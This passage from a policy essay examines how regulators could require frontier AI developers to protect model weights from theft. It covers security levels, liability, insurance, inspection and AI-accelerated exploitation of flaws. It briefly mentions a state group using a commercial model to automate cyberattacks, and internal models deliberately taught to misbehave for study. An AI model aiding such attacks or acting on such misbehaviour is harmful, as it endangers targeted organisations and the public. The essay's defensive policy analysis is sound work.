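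A regulator could apply ordinary proportionality reasoning to the first two levels, which the researchers describe as good practice with little operational burden. The higher levels place a growing burden on employees' private lives and on the exchange of ideas that research depends on. The benefit to the public is also less direct, because a thief still needs data, chips and engineers to turn an insight into a dangerous model. The researchers did not say which insights deserve which level, so a regulator would have to decide that first. It might reasonably require strict protection only for the few insights that would make a dangerous capability much easier to build.

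### Lessons that transfer with little change

Much of what regulators have already decided about personal data applies to AI developers almost as it stands:

- **Act on test results.** A red team's warning about weights will weigh as heavily as Capita's penetration tests did. A developer that postpones a repair should record the security reasons and reduce the risk in the meantime.
- **Protect every copy.** Advanced had MFA on most of its systems, and the attackers used an account without it. One forgotten copy of the weights can undo the protection around all the others.
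- **Withdraw access when people leave.** Coupang did not promptly replace a key that a departing employee had been able to use. Developers need to do so for any key that opens the weights, including those held by contractors.
- **Have enough people to answer alerts.** Monitoring did not help Capita when one analyst could not keep up, and weights may be gone within days.
- **Keep logs.** Microsoft could not establish how it had lost its key. A developer without records may be unable to say which version of a model criminals now have, or to prove that its security was appropriate.
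- **Promise only what is in place.** SolarWinds faced a lawsuit over specific claims on its website, and a developer's published framework contains many such claims.
- **Do not wait for a theft.** Sellafield's operator broke the law by missing security checks, although nobody had proved that an attacker had stolen anything.

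## Where does this reasoning fail to scale, and can it be repaired?

The lessons that transfer easily to model weights concern precautions that are cheap, familiar and plainly missing. Proportionality reasoning is weaker when a thief leaves no trace or when the missing precaution costs billions, and those cases matter most for frontier models. Most of the proposed repairs would settle more of what counts as appropriate security before anyone steals a model.

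### Judgement after the loss

The ICO fined Capita about 30 months after the attack, and other companies with similar networks could still learn from the decision. In 30 months, criminals with a stolen frontier model could use it, retrain it and pass it on. The developer would probably have released several newer models before a regulator ruled on the security of the old one.

The legal duty applies before any theft. The prospect of a penalty gives companies a reason to act early, and a regulator may punish a weakness that nobody has exploited, as the Irish authority did when Meta stored passwords in readable form. But the authority learned of that weakness because Meta reported it. A state that copies a model for its own use has no reason to reveal the theft by demanding a ransom or offering the model for sale, so the regulator may never hear of it.

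*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a 2024 talk by the head of the non-profit Palisade Research, argued that victims never detect most state attacks. It cited target lists leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA), most of whose entries do not appear among publicly known victims. Some of those targets may have noticed an attack and kept quiet, so the comparison is weak evidence about detection, but it is better evidence that a regulator relying on public reports would miss most cases.

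A duty to report would help with the thefts that developers notice. A bill before the U.S. Congress defines the theft or copying of model weights as a "covered incident" for companies that supply frontier models to the Defense Department. Under California's law, by contrast, a theft may not have to be reported until someone is hurt.

Inspection would reach further. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would place federal examiners inside the leading developers, with full access to buildings and models, to check protection against theft and misuse while models are still in development. It borrows from bank supervision and from the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in contractors' factories. Senator Maria Cantwell's plan to regulate frontier AI would combine mandatory standards with continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026). A July 2026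 Senate bill concentrates on testing models before public release (U.S. Senate, 2026). That is late for weight security, because a thief can take the weights as soon as training produces them.

Sellafield shows that a company can neglect a plan its regulator has approved. Examiners with full access would also give a spy more people to bribe or impersonate. If a regulator had accepted a developer's security, it would struggle to call the same security inadequate after a theft. That is fair to the developer, but it means the developer could use the regulator's mistake as a defence.

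Prior approval can also give a government power that outsiders cannot check. Under the US executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government an early look at certain models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Four months later, the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the order's classified threshold with the EU AI Office's powers, which rest on a published law. The EU example shows that a government can examine models without keeping its criteria secret.

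### When a handful of companies set the custom

Regulators often judge a company against its peers. The ICO compared Capita's alert targets with those of 16 other companies, and the PIPC pointed to SK Telecom's two rivals. There are too few frontier developers for this comparison to work well, and if all of them have postponed the same measure, each can cite the others in its defense.

Companies also have a reason to postpone investing in security. Nevo notes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company that invests heavily on its own puts itself at a disadvantage against rivals that do not.

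Hand's ruling in *The T.J. Hooper* lets a court find a whole industry careless, and a regulator can compare AI developers with companies in other industries. Cloud companies, for example, already limit what one signing key can open. Such comparisons work for keys, passwords and alerts, but they are less useful for measures specific to weights, such as a limit on the data leaving a training cluster. Few other organisations have had to protect such a large and valuable file while hundreds of people experiment with it.

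An outside authority could instead set the standard. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes a government hazard scale, which NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish within six months. Each level would carry its own safeguards, as biosafety levels do for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Developers could then no longer choose different targets for the same danger, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind have done for models that could help with biological weapons. The scale could also be more exact than the companies' policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Anthropic's policy for describing only vaguely how much effort should go into containing a model and for setting no measurable threshold.

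Many of the people who know enough to write such a standard work for the companies it would bind. In a letter to the US Senate, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other organisations insisted that the government, not the companies, should set binding rules. If a regulator adopts an industry document, parts of it may need to change. For example, the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues adapts US government rules for rooms that hold classified information, but has the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the building. That is reasonable in a voluntary standard meant to help companies prepare, but a regulator would need someone independent to do it.

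Testers must also be able to place each model on the scale. Biosafety levels sort organisms whose effects scientists have studied for decades, but a model's abilities change with the tools and extra training it receives. To allow for this, the July bill covers any model that "could be modified to exhibit" dangerous performance. Read literally, that phrase might cover almost every capable model.

### No record of catastrophe

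The result of the calculation for the $300 million control depended on the chance that a theft leads to disaster, and there are no past cases from which to estimate it. There is better evidence that states will try to steal. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US commission on China, describes hacking as one of several ways China acquires American technology, along with buying data from vendors and intercepting it in transit. The Palisade Research talk cites the theft of plans for the F-35 fighter, which the US government had strong reasons to protect.

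These cases do not show what would happen if a model were stolen. A case of misuse gives slightly better evidence. RUSI, relying on Anthropic's account, describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model, together with the group's own software, to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. States are therefore willing to attack with AI, but this group did not need to steal weights to do so.

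The missing probability matters little when a precaution takes as little effort as deleting a forgotten file. It becomes a problem when the precaution is expensive. In the United States, it is also a problem for meeting the FTC's requirement that harm be "likely".

One repair is to specify in advance which attacker the security must stop, as US nuclear regulators do. An authority then has to decide which models need that protection. Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 mainly for a developer close to fully automating its own AI research, because a state that stole such a model could use it to build better ones. Testers can measure, at least roughly, whether a model is near that point without estimating how often thefts lead to disaster. But if an authority set the security level too high, experience might never reveal the mistake, because a year without a theft could mean either that the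 security worked or that nobody tried.

The other repair is to require precautions unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk they reduce. If the chance of disaster after a theft is only 1%, the developer could leave out the $300 million control under a disproportion factor of three but would have to buy it under a factor of ten. Nobody has established the right factor for AI models, so the factor would become as contentious as the probability. The rule would at least make the developer justify leaving a measure out, which makes sense because the developer knows the most about its own model.

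### Penalties that ignore most of the harm

The EU can fine a developer with turnover of €20 billion at most €600 million. Even if every theft led to the maximum fine, a three-percentage-point reduction in the yearly chance of theft would save that developer only €18 million a year in expected fines, far too little to justify buying the control. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness in a model for use in a future war. The company might lose nothing for years, because the weakness doesn't affect its profits in peacetime.

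Developers have other reasons to protect their weights, which are among their most valuable property. The Palisade Research speaker, who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed in 2024 that such incentives might be enough for SL3, and for SL4 at some companies, but not for SL5. Two years later *Closing the AI Security Gap*, another assessment from outside the companies, placed the leading developers at roughly SL3, with some measures from SL4. Anthropic, for instance, lets only approved programs run on some systems and limits outgoing data, but it enforces that limit through its network rather than the hardware SL4 calls for.

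Liability could make developers pay for more of the external harm. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making them strictly liable for events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, and courts would no longer need to decide whether security was appropriate. But a company cannot pay more than it has. If the developer could pay at most $20 billion of a $100 billion disaster, and a theft had a 10% chance of causing one, the control would save the developer about $120 million a year, including the business it would otherwise lose, which is still too little to make the control worth buying.

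Compulsory insurance is meant to help with this. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes that a few leading developers carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. They could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive would have little reason to discipline its owner. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expects ordinary insurers to refuse most of this business. They might cover a few hundred million dollars, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the sum insured, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber policies. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that they own together, and threaten to make the insurance industry pool the risk if the developers did not. The US nuclear industry has both a mutual and an insurance pool.

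Insurance premiums would do little to change a developer's decision. The control would reduce the insurer's expected payout on $2 billion of cover by only $6 million a year (3% × 10% × $2 billion), so a fair discount on the premium would be far smaller than the $300 million cost. Any substantial effect would have to come from policy conditions and inspections. Cyber insurers already require MFA, and the American nuclear insurer employs engineers who inspect plants.

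Trout acknowledges several weaknesses. Insurers have done fairly well at pricing risks they recognised, but before 2001 they were unprepared for terrorism. They also find it harder to reduce losses from deliberate crime, such as weight theft. If liability depends on negligence, courts tend to compare a company with its industry. A single insurer for all the developers would therefore profit from keeping industry standards low, an incentive that strict liability would remove.

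Nuclear insurance also leaves much of the possible damage uncovered. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that US law caps the industry's liability at the insurance available to it, but this does not limit the damage an accident can cause. The European scheme that *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes requires at least €1.5 billion across private, national and international layers. The same paper predicts disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident". If weights were stolen, victims might also have to show which model the attackers used.

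A ban on training or releasing a model until its developer reaches a set security level would be a stronger incentive than either. If a developer has revenue of $8 billion and expects a new model to bring in a quarter of that, a six-week delay would cost it about as much as the maximum EU fine. But a ban on release leaves the finished model inside the company, where a thief can still reach it. A ban on training would avoid this, but developers often cannot tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Any such ban also stops useful work if the authority has set the level wrongly.

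### Could cost excuse everyone?

If a small company can leave out a measure because it is too expensive, the largest companies might argue that SL5 is too expensive for them. The Palisade Research speaker guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but said this was not a careful estimate. If a regulator accepted that such a cost was disproportionate, it would not require SL5 of anyone, even the developers of the most dangerous models.

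A regulator would not have to accept the argument. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $380 billion a month earlier, and that the companies have spent the money they raised mainly on computing power. A company that can raise this much capital has chosen how to spend it. But money cannot quickly produce the secure chips and buildings that SL5 needs, and it cannot replace the research time that strict controls would take.

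Nevo proposes that the US government supply what companies cannot. It would start with a feasibility study, then build small pilot facilities for running models but not training them. These facilities could also house a model found to be critical to national security only after it was trained. The government would then build full-scale secure data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. It would own these centres and run them through partnerships like those at the national laboratories.

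Public money for some of the world's most valuable companies is hard to defend if the companies keep the profits. The best arguments for it are that the public would receive most of the protection and that US nuclear rules already leave attacks by enemy states to the government. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) likewise treats the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. A shared building would also create new risks, because one successful operation might reach several companies' models and whoever controlled the building could decide which companies got to use it.

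Nevo stresses "optionality", meaning developing the tools for SL5 without necessarily using them yet, so that preparation does not slow research. This is sensible for anything that takes years to build, but it leaves open who decides when to switch to SL5. The time taken to switch also matters. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a UK government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks double at least every four months. At that rate, measured capabilities would nearly triple during the six months the SL5 Task Force allows for the switch.

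A cheaper approach is to protect fewer models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends roughly SL4 for models that a company uses internally and that pose more risk than its best public model. Some of these models haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have deliberately taught others to misbehave to study them. The company would first need a list of every such model. The restrictions would mainly burden the researchers who use these models, so the paper proposes asking staff which restrictions they could work under. It warns that plans that ignore the costs of implementation will lead to further inertia.

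### What regulators can know

CNAS (2025), a US think tank, found that expertise in advanced AI remains concentrated in a handful of companies while the government tries to catch up. This gap matters less when a regulator is judging basic failures. The ICO did not need to understand Capita's network better than Capita did, because the company's own tests and alert records supplied the evidence. A regulator needs more than a company's records to judge a developer's claim that it could withstand a foreign intelligence service, because the best evidence of what such a service can do is usually secret.

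*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), in the US defence law for 2026, addresses part of this by requiring the NSA to write and update guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by states. The NSA may publish or classify the guidance. Nevo proposes going further, with regular intelligence reports to developers and faster security clearances for important staff. Every three months, the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would also test the most important AI systems by attacking them, using break-ins, insiders' credentials and software flaws unknown to the makers. Developers would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

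Such exercises would be far more realistic than ordinary penetration tests, but agencies may be reluctant to use their best methods. A secret flaw can cost millions of dollars to find and loses its value once someone notices and repairs it. If agencies hold back, the results might make a developer look safer than it is.

Secret guidance is also hard to enforce publicly. A developer whose staff lacked clearance could argue, with better reason than Wyndham did, that nobody had told it what the law required. A court might have to review the evidence in private. The EU's AI Office, which has the clearest legal duty to enforce, has no automatic access to American intelligence.

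### When AI finds the flaws

*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the average time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Federal Government Should Partner with Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (2026).

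A measure can therefore quickly go from good practice to negligence. The North American grid standards allow companies 35 days between checks for new patches, which is 84 times as long as those 10 hours. A regulator that accepted 35 days for a developer's main servers would be allowing weeks of exposure to any attacker with a capable model.

AI also makes RAND's security levels a less reliable guide to which attackers they will stop. RAND defined its classes of attacker by people, time and money, so SL3 should stop ten experienced professionals working for several months. If each of them can direct an AI model that does the work of several specialists, the group may be as capable as one from the class above. The same SL3 measures would then stop fewer attackers. An authority that specifies in advance which attacker to defend against would have to describe what that attacker can do and revise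 the description often.

The flexible legal test has an advantage here because it can adapt without new legislation. Once tools that find flaws become widely available, searching one's own code with them becomes part of the state of the art. A frontier developer has little excuse for not doing this, since it often has the best tools before anyone else. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can benefit from AI before attackers catch up. It asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. OpenAI has a commercial interest in how such rules turn out, but it could hardly object to the principle after asking for them.

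Even so, regulators would have to allow for the time defenders need to adopt new tools. Nevo points out that an attacker can use a new tool at once, while a company has to evaluate, approve and install one without disrupting its systems. If a defence became available only three months before a theft, a developer would have a stronger fair-notice argument than Wyndham or Capita had.

Another response is to depend less on fast repairs. The SL5 draft minimizes the software near the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a more radical design, the secure weight module. This tamper-resistant device would store the weights and perform every calculation on them, with only a narrow connection to the outside. It would remove the general-purpose software in which attackers usually find flaws. The module is still a proposal, and a flaw in its hardware could be much harder to fix than a flaw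 in software.

### Borders and downloadable models

No national rule binds every developer, and even within the United States the duties differ by state. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* describes an Illinois law that will require large frontier developers to adopt safeguards against weight theft from 1 January 2027, whereas California mainly requires them to publish and follow their own plans. ARI and its co-signatories want a federal minimum that states may exceed. This would reduce the inconsistency between states, but it would not bind a company that develops and sells its models only in China.

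Governments have more power over companies in their own territory, and using it can have wide effects. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). An order like this cannot withdraw a model whose weights are already public. Khawam argues that export controls can still help with such models, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

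Openly released models also reduce the benefit of secrecy, because a regulator should count only the danger that a theft adds. Suppose a theft has a 10% chance of leading to disaster, but half of that danger would arise anyway because an equivalent open model will appear within months. The theft then adds only 5%, and the $300 million control now costs more than the expected harm it prevents. RUSI reports that the gap between open and closed models "has narrowed sharply" and that some open models are approaching the frontier in tests of cyberattack skills. It gives no measurement of how far open models lag, and it doubts the common estimate of a few months.

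This argument is a good reason to lower protection as open models catch up, which the EU's Code of Practice already allows, but a poor reason to leave today's best models exposed. RUSI accepts that closed models are still the best at reasoning about how to exploit flaws, and unreleased models may be further ahead. A delay of a few months can also be valuable if defenders use it to repair the flaws the new model finds. It would be much less valuable against a danger that takes years to prepare for, such as an engineered disease.

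Controls on closed models may also push users towards open ones. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and expects more countries to choose open models if the US government can cut off access to American ones overnight. Greater secrecy in one country could then lead more countries to use models that no developer can monitor or withdraw. An international agreement on security would reduce this problem only if it also covered decisions to publish weights. Countries that rely on open models would have good reason to refuse such an agreement.

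### The case for a flexible standard

A defender of the present approach can point out that Article 32 has applied to cloud storage, password managers and ransomware without a change in wording. A regulator's mistake also affects only one company at a time, whereas if a fixed security level includes a wrong measure, every developer may spend money on it until someone revises the rule. RUSI adds that too much attention to frontier threats can distract from basic weaknesses in passwords, phishing defences and suppliers' software. Most of the security decisions also concerned these weaknesses.

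Heavy security would also slow research, possibly a great deal. The SL5 draft would require large transfers between isolated sites to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that developers might train a model across several sites by carrying updates between them once a day. Safety researchers would be slower too, because they need to examine models from the inside. Dividing knowledge among small groups could also make wrongdoing harder to notice, and ARI's letter relies partly on whistleblowers' disclosures.

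Strict security requirements can also concentrate power. Few companies could afford the highest levels, so requiring them widely would protect the largest developers from competition. RUSI uses "securitisation" to mean treating an issue as such an urgent threat that a small group decides it outside ordinary politics. It warns that companies may give way to a government that is both an important customer and the judge of their security, and that most people outside Silicon Valley and a small circle in Washington are left with little influence over the consequences.

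These are strong objections to imposing SL4 or SL5 on every capable model. They are weaker against a fixed minimum close to SL3 for models that tests have shown to be dangerous, since most of those measures already exist and a regulator would probably expect many of them anyway. A flexible standard also adapts only as regulators decide cases, and none has yet published a decision about the theft of a frontier model's weights, so for now each developer largely decides for itself what "adequate" means.

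Congress has combined the two approaches in a narrower field. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* provides for a framework in which security is "proportional" to the national security risk from theft of or tampering with an AI system, and which addresses highly capable attackers separately. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* explains that the framework covers model weights and source code, but only for AI that the Defense Department acquires. It would not cover a developer's most capable model if the developer kept that model for its own research.
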